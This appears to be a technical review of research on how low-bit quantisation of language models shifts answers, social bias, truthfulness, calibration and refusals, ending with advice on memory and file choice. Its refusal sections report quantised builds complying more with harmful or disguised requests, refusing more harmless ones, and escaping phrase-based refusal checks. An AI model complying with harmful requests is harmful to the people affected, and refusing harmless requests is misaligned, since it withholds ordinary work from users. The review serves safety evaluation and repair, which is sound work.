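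Neither measure converts directly into a number of changed answers. Qamar and colleagues measured a total variation of 0.56 for the Teuken build that flipped 4.84% of its PIQA answers. They calculated total variation over the whole vocabulary at the first token after the prompt, but chose each answer by scoring only the options offered. Most of the shift in probability was therefore probably between tokens that didn't affect the choice.

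### Social bias under stable averages

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) ran the largest study of flips in social bias, *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. They tested 50 quantised versions of ten models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on 13 bias datasets. All 50 used four or eight bits, and none was a GGUF build.

Some of these datasets have multiple-choice questions about social groups. In BBQ, for example, a short story mentions two people but leaves out the fact needed to answer the question, so the right answer is "can't be determined". After correction for multiple comparisons, 11.4% of the overall bias scores had changed significantly, about equally often for better and for worse. Even where the overall score didn't change significantly, 13% to 14% of answers flipped on BBQ and on a word-association test.

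The highest flip rate, 21%, comes from a dataset of multi-turn conversations and is less reliable because another language model, Llama Guard 3, classified the replies as biased or unbiased. A graduate student checked a sample from other datasets and found that 64% of the changes Llama Guard had detected were real, with only about half real in some datasets.

As the margin account predicts, uncertain answers changed most. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty by how evenly the original model spread its probability over the options. The most uncertain answers flipped 10% to 20% of the time, and confident ones less than 2% of the time on most datasets. Further training that made a model less certain before quantisation also made its answers flip more often, which suggests that uncertainty causes flips and doesn't just correlate with them. Larger models did not consistently flip less than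 smaller ones.

Answer flips that cancel out overall can still affect social groups differently. Across the quantised versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased BBQ answers fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men. The study's headline range of −14.1% to +18.6% is wider, but its two ends come from different models.

A bias score can miss all of this if answers aren't compared item by item. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights at eight and four bits, in five languages. They conclude that quantisation consistently degrades fairness, but their scores moved in both directions. Most changes were small, though some versions of Gemma changed more.

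### Bias at three bits

Rath and Maliakkal did reach three bits. They used MLX, the format for Apple computers, with one scale for every 64 weights, where Q3_K has one for every 16. Each build answered 12,148 BBQ questions with missing information five times. The table covers only the questions on which the original never chose the stereotyped answer, and gives the share of these on which the build chose it at least once:

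| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 27.5% |

New stereotyped answers increase greatly from four bits to three in all three models, and the rise in perplexity didn't predict the size of the increase. Qwen's perplexity rose more than twice as much as Mistral's, but Qwen gave new stereotyped answers on far fewer questions.

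Rath and Maliakkal call this new bias, and argue that the models fall back on stereotypes learned before instruction tuning. Their averages suggest a simpler explanation, that the three-bit models had become worse at withholding judgement. The share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, while stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. Since BBQ has only three options, the remaining answers, which named the other person, must have risen from about 6% to 13%. Both kinds of answer rose by nearly the same amount, so there is little sign that stereotypes drove the new guesses.

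The word "new" is also too strong. The models answered at a temperature of 0.3, which makes the most likely answer even more likely. If the original model gave "unknown" a probability of 0.6 and the stereotyped answer 0.3, it would choose the stereotype about 9% of the time at that temperature. There is a 62% chance that the stereotype wouldn't appear in five tries, and the question would then count as free of bias. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, found that quantisation mostly made existing mistakes more frequent and that only 0.18% of the failures were new.

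Other research at three bits used AWQ and GPTQ. One such study found that aggressive quantisation slightly increased stereotyping in generated text, according to *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026).

Ferrara's own tests are the most direct evidence on GGUF. He gave Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B the openings of 160 articles that began with a stereotype, and had each build continue every opening five times. Two other language models judged whether each continuation endorsed or rebutted the stereotype. Correcting the stereotype or declining to continue counted as a rebuttal. According to the main judge, the original Qwen model rebutted the stereotype in 85.6% of its answers and the original Gemma model in 63.4%. The judges counted more rebuttals than a human annotator did, so the differences between builds are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

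| Build | Bits per weight | Change in rebuttals (points) | Change in endorsements (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, UD-Q3_K_XL | 4.31 | 0.0 | +1.4 |
| Gemma, UD-Q3_K_XL | 4.01 | +4.4 | −1.5 |
| Qwen, UD-IQ2_XXS | 2.79 | −24.8 | −0.1 |
| Gemma, UD-IQ2_XXS | 2.22 | −27.6 | +16.9 |

Both three-bit builds kept the behaviour, but both two-bit builds lost much of it. The Qwen two-bit build only repeated the article's opening, instead of continuing it, in 26% of its answers, and these account for nearly all of its lost rebuttals. The Gemma two-bit build continued the article but endorsed the stereotype more often, by 17 points according to the first judge and 5 according to the second.

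Ferrara tested nothing between 2.79 and 4.01 bits per weight, the range that includes most three-bit GGUF files. A Q3_K_S or IQ3_XXS build of Qwen could behave like either the 2.79-bit or the 4.01-bit version. The good results at around four bits don't contradict Rath and Maliakkal's findings, because those came from much smaller models that had to answer with a single letter.

### False statements and confidence

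Kurt's TruthfulQA scores hardly changed under Q3_K, but that test scores only prepared answers. Most of the other evidence goes no lower than four bits. In *ACE-Compression* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.1% on the same version of TruthfulQA at 16 bits and between 61.5% and 63.1% with three four-bit methods. The standard errors were 1.6 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Rath and Maliakkal cite earlier work in which Llama 2 chat models produced noticeably more false statements at four bits, in fields including biomedicine and finance.

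A model's score could also stay the same while its preference for the right answers weakens. *HiFA4* (2026) reports smaller margins on TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, even on questions that the model still answered correctly. That study reduced the attention calculation, not the weights, to four bits, so it shows only that the effect is possible.

The clearest evidence of false statements from three-bit GGUF models is still the rare-word test by Singh and colleagues, in which a Q3_K_M build of Qwen2.5-3B wrote fluent but wrong definitions. The fall in "unknown" answers on BBQ is a related problem, because a model that guesses when the facts are missing will make more unsupported claims. I found no study that counts false statements in long, open-ended answers from three-bit GGUF builds.

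Confidence can stay accurate on average even when decisions change. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 80% of the questions where it gives its answer an 80% probability. In the *Sirius-Tiamat* tests, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 5.9 points for the original and 4.3 points at three bits, but 15.3% of the decisions had flipped. Because calibration is an average, a well-calibrated build may still be confident about different questions from the original.

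### Who needs the same answers

For someone asking occasional questions, balanced flips probably matter little, because the build is right about as often as the original and the user never sees the original's answer. Chat programs also usually choose tokens partly at random, so the original could answer differently on another try. Ferrara checked whether any of five answers to a prompt endorsed a stereotype. On one set of prompts, the result differed between the original Qwen and its eight- to four-bit builds for 9% to 13% of prompts, about as many as random sampling alone would have produced. A fair count of flips therefore needs either fixed token selection or a second run of the original for comparison.

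Flips matter more to someone who has already checked the original model's answers and wants to keep relying on them. A company might have approved a model's replies to 500 standard customer questions, or set a probability threshold above which a program acts without human review. If it switches to a three-bit build with equal accuracy, it can't tell from the accuracy figure which approvals still hold. Almeida Felicio gives stored answers and regression tests (automatic checks that a new version behaves like the old one) as similar cases.

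*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested reward models, which score other models' replies so that a training or selection program can prefer the better one. In a four-bit version of a reward model with a billion weights, 3.99% of the preferences flipped, while accuracy changed by 0.03 points. Anyone using the scores to pick a single reply would sometimes get a different one.

Changed answers matter most when each one affects a different person. If a model screens job applications and quantisation turns 60 good decisions into bad ones and 50 bad decisions into good ones, the 50 corrections don't help the other 60 applicants. If the losses fall mainly on one group, as Hua and colleagues' results suggest they can, the quantised model is less fair than the original even though its accuracy is almost the same.

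## Refusal of harmful requests

Instruction tuning teaches a chat model to decline some requests, and quantisation can change which ones it declines. Researchers usually measure this with a refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the model declines. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared refusal rates in six models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The tests covered GGUF builds from eight bits down to Q2_K, and AWQ and GPTQ builds at four bits. Q3_K_S was the only three-bit type tested, so the results don't cover Q3_K_M, Q3_K_L or the IQ3 types.

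### Six models at Q3_K_S and Q2_K

Kadadekar examined whether checking only a build's general quality could miss a loss of refusals. The quality tests used ordinary tasks, such as summarising and answering questions, and the main score was BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. Kadadekar called a build a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than two points while its refusal rate fell by at least ten.

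Of the six Q3_K_S builds, only Llama 3.2 1B met this definition. Its quality rose by 0.98 points and its refusals fell by 13.64 points. At Q2_K, Qwen2.5 7B met it with a 12.27-point fall in refusals, and Mistral 7B narrowly missed it because its quality fell by 2.12 points. No build at Q4_K_M or above met it.

The GGUF builds ran in Ollama. If the Llama 3.2 1B file came from Ollama's own library, it is the Q3_K_S build that solved only six of 164 programming problems in Patodiya's tests. BERTScore would then have failed to detect severe damage to the model's abilities as well as the change in refusals.

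### Counting phrases or asking a judge

The 13.64-point fall comes from a program that searches each reply for about 15 typical refusal phrases. Kadadekar also had another language model, Gemma 3 12B, read the replies and label each one as refusing or complying. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which describes the same measurements in more detail, gives both refusal rates (in per cent):

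| Model | Baseline, phrases | Q3_K_S, phrases | Q2_K, phrases | Baseline, judge | Q3_K_S, judge | Q2_K, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 93.6 | 80.0 | 36.8 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.4 | 95.0 | 92.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84.1 | 84.5 | 34.1 | 91.8 | 93.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2 | 84.5 | 80.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 96.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 19.1 | 12.3 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 82.9 |
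| Phi-2 | 58.6 | 56.4 | 55.0 | 70.0 | 78.2 | 79.1 |

(The baseline is the 16-bit model, or a Q8_0 build for the two 7B models.)

By the judge's scores, the Q3_K_S build of Llama 3.2 1B lost 3.6 points, not 13.6. The largest change at Q3_K_S was a rise of about 8 points, in Phi-2. The Q2_K figures are less certain, because Kadadekar's paper gives 16.4 points as the largest judge-measured change at Q2_K, but no change in this table exceeds 9.1.

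The phrase list misses contractions such as "I can't" and hedged refusals. Mistral 7B often refuses in these ways, which is why its baseline refusal rate is 23.6% by the phrase list and 91.3% by the judge. In Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), the two measures differ by more than 20 points for 23 of the 51 combinations of model and format. Rounding can also change how a model words its refusals. Llama 3.2 3B's phrase-list score rose by almost 19 points at Q3_K_S, although the judge found that the model had refused every request both times.

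The fall in Llama 3.2 1B's phrase count is unlikely to be due to chance. Banterhearts puts the smallest reliably detectable change at 18.3 points, but that threshold corresponds to about 120 prompts and a refusal rate near 50%. With 220 prompts and rates of 94% and 80%, the standard error of the 14-point fall is about 3 points. But much of the fall probably consists of refusals worded in ways the phrase count misses, so the judge's figure is the better estimate of how often the build began to comply.

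The judge is less reliable at very low bit widths because it had only two labels and had to count gibberish as either refusal or compliance. At Q2_K, the refusal rate for Llama 3.2 1B fell to 36.8% by phrase count but was still 97.7% by the judge's labels, and some of those "refusals" may be gibberish. A third label for invalid answers avoids this problem. When Al Hakim and colleagues quantised Gemma-7B with SmoothQuant, the share of safe answers fell from 92.9% to zero, but the share of unsafe answers also fell, because 99.8% of the answers were invalid.

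Kadadekar also proposes a warning sign based on how much the openings of a build's refusals have changed. With a cut-off chosen on the same data, it flagged all nine hidden dangers and the near miss, and rated 23 of 45 builds as low-risk. Part of this success comes from the method itself, because a build that rewords its refusals matches fewer of the fixed phrases, so its phrase count falls even if it refuses just as often.

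### Four-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds

Seven of Kadadekar's 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds were hidden dangers, with refusal-phrase counts 12 to 68 points below the baseline. The judge's scores also showed large losses in several of them. By those scores, Llama 3.2 1B had a refusal rate of 62.6% with AWQ and 55.7% with GPTQ, compared with 100% for the original model. The Q4_K_M build of the same model, at a similar bit width, had a rate of 99.5%.

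Some of that gap may come from the software. The GGUF builds, including the 16-bit baseline, ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in the transformers library. The quality scores of the two Llama 3.2 1B builds rose by more than eight points, and it would be strange for rounding alone to cause that. Banterhearts attributes the rise to models writing longer and better text when they comply with harmful requests than when they refuse, but the quality tests consisted of ordinary tasks rather than harmful requests. A difference in set-up could have both raised the quality scores and lowered the refusal rates, though Banterhearts reports using the same prompt templates in both programs. Running the 16-bit model in transformers too would settle whether it did.

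Other tests of AWQ and GPTQ found much smaller changes. Al Hakim and colleagues used English prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers. AWQ lowered the share of safe answers from 83.3% to 80.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and raised it from 92.9% to 93.7% in Gemma-7B. Both changes are smaller than the variation between runs. Safety fell more in Korean and Arabic than in English, according to the published version of their paper.

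The best four-bit method also depends on the model. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, put 1,067 difficult questions to two models and had Gemma 2 27B judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of safe answers:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 93.1 | 84.8 |
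| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK, which keeps the most influential parts of each tensor at higher precision, was the safest four-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. Two-bit AQLM was also safer than four-bit QuIP# on Llama, so fewer bits don't always mean less safe answers. Kharinaev and colleagues didn't test any three-bit or GGUF builds.

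### From four bits to three

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, did test three bits, though not in GGUF. They quantised Llama-2-7b-chat with four methods and measured how often it complied with harmful requests:

| Bits | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% |
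| 2 | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% |

With QLoRA, AWQ, AQLM and LLM-QAT, compliance with harmful requests rose far more from four bits to three than from eight to four. The paper describes the step from four bits to three as the steepest, but in percentage points this is true only for QLoRA and AWQ. With AQLM and LLM-QAT, compliance rose slightly more from three bits to two.

The absolute rates are a poor measure of the effect of rounding alone. The original model complied with 0.3% of the requests, so much of the increase in compliance with AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA was already present at eight bits, where rounding barely changes the weights. These three methods also train the model further on sample conversations, and Chen and colleagues note that even slight further training can weaken a model's refusals. Ordinary GGUF quantisation involves no training, with or without an importance matrix.

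These results make it plausible that three-bit GGUF models refuse harmful requests less often, but they don't predict how much less often. In Kadadekar's judge-scored results, the changes at Q3_K_S were much smaller.

### Why single examples prove little

*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) includes an example in which a 16-bit model declined a request and its four-bit version complied. Such a pair does not show that quantisation reduces refusal overall, because similar pairs occur even when it has no overall effect. The clearest evidence for this is Kaya's *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), which studied three models with 3 to 4 billion weights at four and eight bits, but not at three.

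Kaya used eight-bit builds as a control. Running the original model twice with fixed token selection gave identical replies. The eight-bit builds matched the original's reply word for word on only 7% to 35% of requests, depending on the model, and the judge's verdict differed on 3% to 10% of requests. These differences nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. A change in a four-bit build's behaviour can therefore be attributed to quantisation only if the overall rate changes, and by more than it does in the eight-bit build.

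Kaya's main four-bit builds, one for each model, used MLX's default method, in which 64 weights share a scale and an offset. Kaya tested them in two ways. One test used 562 harmful requests and put the model under direct pressure to comply, while the other used 400 requests whose wording disguised their purpose. A judge model labelled the replies, and a McNemar test compared the builds request by request. The table gives the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points:

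| Requests | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressured | 0.0 | **+6.2** | −1.6 |
| Disguised | **−10.3** | −2.3 | +3.8 |

Only the two figures in bold were significant after correction for multiple tests. Qwen2.5-3B complied with 24.2% of the pressured requests, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the disguised requests, down from 45.0%.

Other researchers have reported similarly mixed results. According to Kaya's summary, Prasad and Pal (2026) found little change at four bits in some models and more refusals in others. Park, Kim and Lee (2026) tested GGUF builds in conversations with a manipulated format and found that two-bit failures occurred mostly in the smallest models.

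### Lost ability, fragile refusal or a particular error

Kaya considers three possible reasons for these shifts. Quantisation may weaken the model in general, including its ability to refuse. Refusal may be fragile, so that any change of similar size to the weights would shift a given model's refusals in the same direction. Or the particular pattern of rounding errors may determine the shift.

General loss of ability explains little of the change in compliance. Kaya measured ability by how well each build predicted the original model's replies to harmless prompts. MXFP4, another four-bit format, raised Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity on those replies by 30% without making it comply more under pressure. The default format raised perplexity by only 15% but made the model more compliant. In Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ and the default format raised perplexity by about the same amount (3% to 4%), but only the default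 format changed compliance significantly. Kaya ran no task benchmark, so the loss of some specific skill could still explain the change.

To separate the other two explanations, Kaya made artificial errors of the same size as the real ones. If *W* is an original tensor and *Ŵ* its rounded version, the rounding error is

$$E = \hat{W} - W$$

Three artificial models used a shuffled copy of *E*, with each error moved to another weight in the same group of 64. Three more used random noise, scaled so that every row of the tensor changed by the same total amount. Kaya also scaled the real error itself, using weights

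$$W + aE$$

Setting *a* to 1 gives the real four-bit model, and −1 reverses every rounding error. These are the resulting changes in harmful compliance, along with those of two other four-bit builds:

| Weights | Qwen2.5-3B, pressured requests | Llama-3.2-3B, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed error (*a* = −1) | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error (*a* = 0.5) | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real four-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
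| Twice the error (*a* = 2) | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Average of six artificial errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Compliance changed almost in proportion to the real error, and the estimated changes had the opposite sign when the error was reversed. The artificial errors had an average effect close to zero in both models. So the direction of each shift comes from the particular rounding error, not simply from how that model reacts to damage.

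Refusal in Llama-3.2-3B is still fragile. Individual results varied widely around the average, from −7.3 to +6.5 points. Two of the three shuffled errors lowered compliance by at least 6 points, and one of the random errors raised it by 6.5. An error of this size can evidently change refusal substantially without the structure of quantisation, and the pattern of the error determines the direction and size of the change. In Qwen2.5-3B, no artificial error had a significant effect, so the evidence that the particular rounding error matters is stronger for that model.

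The half-size error in Llama-3.2-3B is also a warning about perplexity. It raised perplexity by only about 0.5% but lowered compliance by 5.8 points.

Q4_K_M didn't significantly change compliance in either of the affected models, although the judge's verdict still changed for 12% to 16% of the requests. Its extra bits don't explain this in Qwen2.5-3B, because Q4_K_M averages 5.00 bits per weight there, the same as an MLX build with groups of 32 weights that raised compliance by 4.1 points. Kaya made the GGUF builds without an importance matrix. A matrix changes the rounding errors, so a build with one might behave differently.

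Rounding errors roughly double from four bits to three. When Kaya doubled the error, it caused shifts of 11 and 18 points, so changes of that size are conceivable in a three-bit build. But three-bit rounding produces a new pattern of errors rather than simply doubling each four-bit error, so these results don't show whether a Q3_K_M build of either model would comply more, less or the same amount.

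### Refusing harmless requests

A build that complies with fewer harmful requests isn't necessarily safer, because it may be refusing more of everything. Kaya checked this with two sets of harmless requests. One contained plain questions that sound alarming but are safe, and the other had the same kind of wording as the disguised harmful requests. The table gives refusal rates:

| Model | Plain, original | Plain, 4-bit | Disguised style, original | Disguised style, 4-bit |
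|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.2% | 16.8% | 9.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0% | 19.6% | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.6% | 18.8% | 21.0% | 12.4% |

Llama-3.2-3B refused more of the harmless requests written in the disguised style but no more of the plain ones, so it had become more likely to refuse that style rather than better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B accepted more of the harmless requests in the disguised style, and its estimated compliance with the harmful ones also rose, by 3.8 points. The results for the disguised style are exploratory and uncorrected for multiple tests, though the one for Qwen3-4B would be very unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.0003).

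### Measurements inside the model

A tester could detect weakened refusals without sending a model harmful requests if the weakening could be measured from the model's internal activations. The most obvious thing to measure is the refusal direction, a pattern of activations that differs consistently between harmful and harmless prompts and largely controls whether the model refuses. If quantisation distorted this pattern, the model should refuse harmful requests less reliably.

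Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ quantisation barely changed the refusal direction, even in builds that had lost most of their refusals. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after quantisation stayed above 0.97 in every build. The model's uncertainty about its first token and how well its confidence matched its accuracy didn't distinguish the dangerous builds from the others either.

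Kadadekar also looked at the 5% of neurons in each layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Quantisation caused 1.39 times as much error in these neurons as in the rest. That could help explain why refusal is vulnerable, but the ratio was about the same in builds that kept refusing, so it can't be used to identify the ones that stopped.

Kaya measured how strongly each model's internal state pointed along the refusal direction just before the reply. In Qwen2.5-3B, the real rounding error lowered this value and the reversed error raised it, as expected. But the four-bit build's value fell even further on the disguised requests, where its behaviour didn't change. Across 15 builds of this model, the change in this value had a correlation of −0.44 with the change in compliance, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). In Llama-3.2-3B the correlation was −0.54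 (*p* = 0.047), but the doubled error, which changed behaviour most, moved the value the opposite way from what was expected.

### How reliable the judges are

All these studies depend on language models that label replies, so a judge's errors can become a study's findings. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand, without knowing which build had written them. The judge agreed with these labels on 78% to 90% of replies, but that overstates its reliability. When most replies are refusals, two labellers agree often even if one of them pays little attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

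$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. For Qwen3-4B, the observed agreement was 90% but κ was only 0.52, which implies chance agreement of about 79%.

The errors weren't evenly balanced either. The judge labelled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's pressured replies harmful, while the human labels, weighted to represent the full set, put the figure at 38.3%. Many replies began cautiously, started to comply and then hit the 128-token limit. The judge usually counted a reply only if it contained the harmful content itself, whereas Kaya counted one that had clearly begun to provide it. The four-bit build's increase in compliance was 6.2 points by the judge's labels and 19.4 by the human ones (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4), so its direction is much better established than its size. Kaya was also the only human labeller, and saw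 each pair of replies side by side.

Kharinaev and colleagues had five linguists rate the answers and found 92% agreement between their judge and the linguists. But where quantisation had done the most damage, the judge rated more answers as safe than the linguists did. For Llama quantised to two bits with QuIP#, the judge rated 84.3% of answers as safe, while the linguists rated 78.8% as safe and put another 6.3% in a separate category for gibberish and repetition.

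Kadadekar checked the judge against a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4. The two agreed on 89.9% of 11,470 replies, with a κ of 0.87. This makes an error specific to one judge less likely, but two language models can make the same mistakes, and no human labelled the replies. The agreement also does not support the larger estimate for the Q3_K_S build of Llama 3.2 1B, since that loss was already under four points by the first judge's labels.

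### Repairing refusals after quantisation

When a build has lost refusals, the original model can supply the examples needed to restore them. In Q-resafe, Chen and colleagues give both models the same prompts and treat the original's reply as the preferred one and the quantised model's reply as the rejected one. They then train the quantised model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

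$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

averaged over the prompts. Here *y_w* is the preferred reply and *y_l* the rejected one, π₀ gives their probabilities before the repair and π during it, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + e^−z). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply while halving that of the other, the loss falls to 0.223.

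Chen and colleagues train only the weights that seem to matter most for safety. They multiply each weight by the gradient of the loss to estimate how much the model's replies depend on that weight, then update the 60% with the highest scores. They store the updated weights in the same low-precision format, so the model doesn't get larger.

At four bits, this repair reduced harmful compliance in Llama-2-7b-chat from 42.2% to 1.8% in 1.2 hours on a graphics processor. Updating every weight took 2.1 hours and reduced compliance to 1.6%, while updating only the top 20% took half an hour and left it at 13.9%. Ordinary DPO without the selection was just as effective but took 3.8 to 9.6 hours. The preference training therefore accounts for most of the reduction, and choosing the weights mainly saves time. At three bits, the repaired model still complied with 5.9% of the requests, far less than the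 25% to 67% with the other methods but well above the original model's 0.3%.

Protecting the safety-critical weights during quantisation avoids the training. In a second version of Q-resafe, Chen and colleagues kept these weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4. In one of their harder tests, the original model complied with 29.8% of the harmful requests, the ordinary AWQ version with 37.1% and the protected version with 30.6%. Al Hakim and colleagues propose a similar method that also protects weights that affect fairness.

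Neither team tested a GGUF build. llama.cpp lets users choose a type for each tensor but not for individual weights, so they can't apply this protection directly. They could give more bits to whole tensors that contain many safety-critical weights, but this would make the file larger. It would also introduce new rounding errors, which in Kaya's experiments were enough to make refusal more or less frequent.

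## Choosing and testing a three-bit file

Memory is the usual reason for choosing a three-bit build, so the choice starts with a calculation. Multiplying the number of weights by the bits per weight and dividing by eight gives the size of the weights in bytes. The cache of past tokens and some working space come on top:

$$\text{memory} \approx \frac{N b}{8} + 2\,T L h d\,c + W$$

Here *N* is the number of weights, *b* the bits per weight, *T* the number of tokens in the conversation and *W* the working space. For the cache, *L* is the number of blocks, *h* the number of key-value heads in each block, *d* the count of numbers per head and *c* the bytes per number. The factor of 2 covers keys and values.

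A common dilemma is whether to run a 32-billion-weight model at about 3.9 bits or a 14-billion-weight one at 8.5 bits (Q8_0). The cache sizes below assume the dimensions of Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-14B, which have 64 and 48 blocks, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers:

| | 32 billion at 3.9 bits | 14 billion at 8.5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15.6 GB | 14.9 GB |
| 16-bit cache, 8,192 tokens | 2.1 GB | 1.6 GB |
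| Total before working space | 17.7 GB | 16.5 GB |

A graphics card sold as 16 GB usually has 16 GiB, or 17.2 GB. The 14B build just fits, with 0.7 GB left for working space. The 32B build fits only if the user stores the cache at eight bits or halves the length of the conversation, and even then only just. With a 24 GB card, the user doesn't have to choose between the two, because a Q4_K_M build of the 32B model takes about 19.5 GB.

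Model names round the number of weights, which makes the formula's estimate less accurate. For a "27B" model at Q8_0, the formula gives 28.7 GB, but the file takes 29.0 GB, according to the file list in *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026). Recipe names are even less reliable. Ollama's Q3_K_M build of Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B has no three-bit tensors and averages 5.66 bits per weight. If a file already exists, its listed size is more reliable than an estimate based on its name.

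The memory needed beyond the file itself also varies. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) found that llama.cpp's logged buffers added between 2.7% and 19.2% to the size of 24 builds, with a context of only 2,048 tokens. Occasionally a quantisation type needs far more. *A Systematic Evaluation of On-Device LLMs* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured 3,535 MB for a Q3_K build of Qwen2.5-7B on a laptop but 6,910 MB for Q4_0, which should need only slightly more than Q3_K. llama.cpp may have kept a second copy of the Q4_0 weights, rearranged for faster arithmetic.

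### A larger model or more bits?

*Exploring the Trade-Offs* (Lee, Park and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) is the widest comparison. It covers 12 instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 405 billion weights, on 13 datasets. The models were quantised with GPTQ and AWQ, mostly at four bits, and with SmoothQuant and FP8 at eight. The paper includes no GGUF builds and nothing at three bits.

Larger quantised models usually beat smaller unquantised ones, even when the quantised model took up less space. Llama-3.1-8B in four-bit AWQ (4 GB) averaged 67.4% on six standard tests, compared with 61.5% for the 16-bit Llama-3.2-3B (6 GB). A four-bit Llama-2-13B also beat the 16-bit 7B model on average, while taking up less than half the space.

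Lee and colleagues name two exceptions, instruction following (IFEval) and TruthfulQA, and suggest that quantisation especially harms these abilities. Their scores only partly support this. On TruthfulQA, the four-bit 13B model scored below the 7B original (43.6% against 45.3%), but so did the unquantised 13B model, at 44.0%. On IFEval, quantisation lowered the 13B model's score from 37.5% to 33.3%, which put it below the 7B original's 35.3%. The largest loss was 29 points on IFEval, for the 405B model quantised with AWQ. The same model lost only three points with GPTQ at the same bit width.

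Song and colleagues made the comparison with GGUF. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on five benchmarks at several bit widths, and the tensor types they describe for "q3_k" match Q3_K_M. These pairs are roughly equal in size, with sizes calculated from the formula:

| Build | Size (GB) | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | HumanEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, Q3_K_M | 7.3 | 89.0 | 83.9 | 78.9 | 69.5 | 66.9 |
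| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 8.1 | 86.7 | 81.3 | 74.2 | 70.7 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q3_K_M | 3.8 | 84.5 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 63.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Q8_0 | 3.3 | 80.3 | 75.1 | 66.5 | 54.9 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Q3_K_M | 4.0 | 72.0 | 78.9 | 66.5 | 61.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Q8_0 | 3.4 | 65.3 | 73.6 | 60.8 | 48.8 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Q3_K_M | 1.6 | 62.6 | 70.9 | 60.2 | 46.3 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Q8_0 | 1.6 | 59.8 | 67.9 | 60.4 | 37.8 | 46.7 |

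The larger model scores higher in 18 of the 20 comparisons, and its two losses are small enough to be chance. This advantage does not hold at Q2_K, where Llama-3.1-8B beat the Q8_0 build of the 3B model only on HellaSwag and scored 19 points lower on GSM8K.

Song and colleagues put the threshold at about 3.5 bits per weight. They tested Q2_K, at roughly 3.2 bits, and Q3_K_M, at roughly 4, but nothing in between, so the exact figure is uncertain. Q3_K_S and the smaller IQ3 recipes fall in that gap, so the case for using them to run a larger model is weaker.

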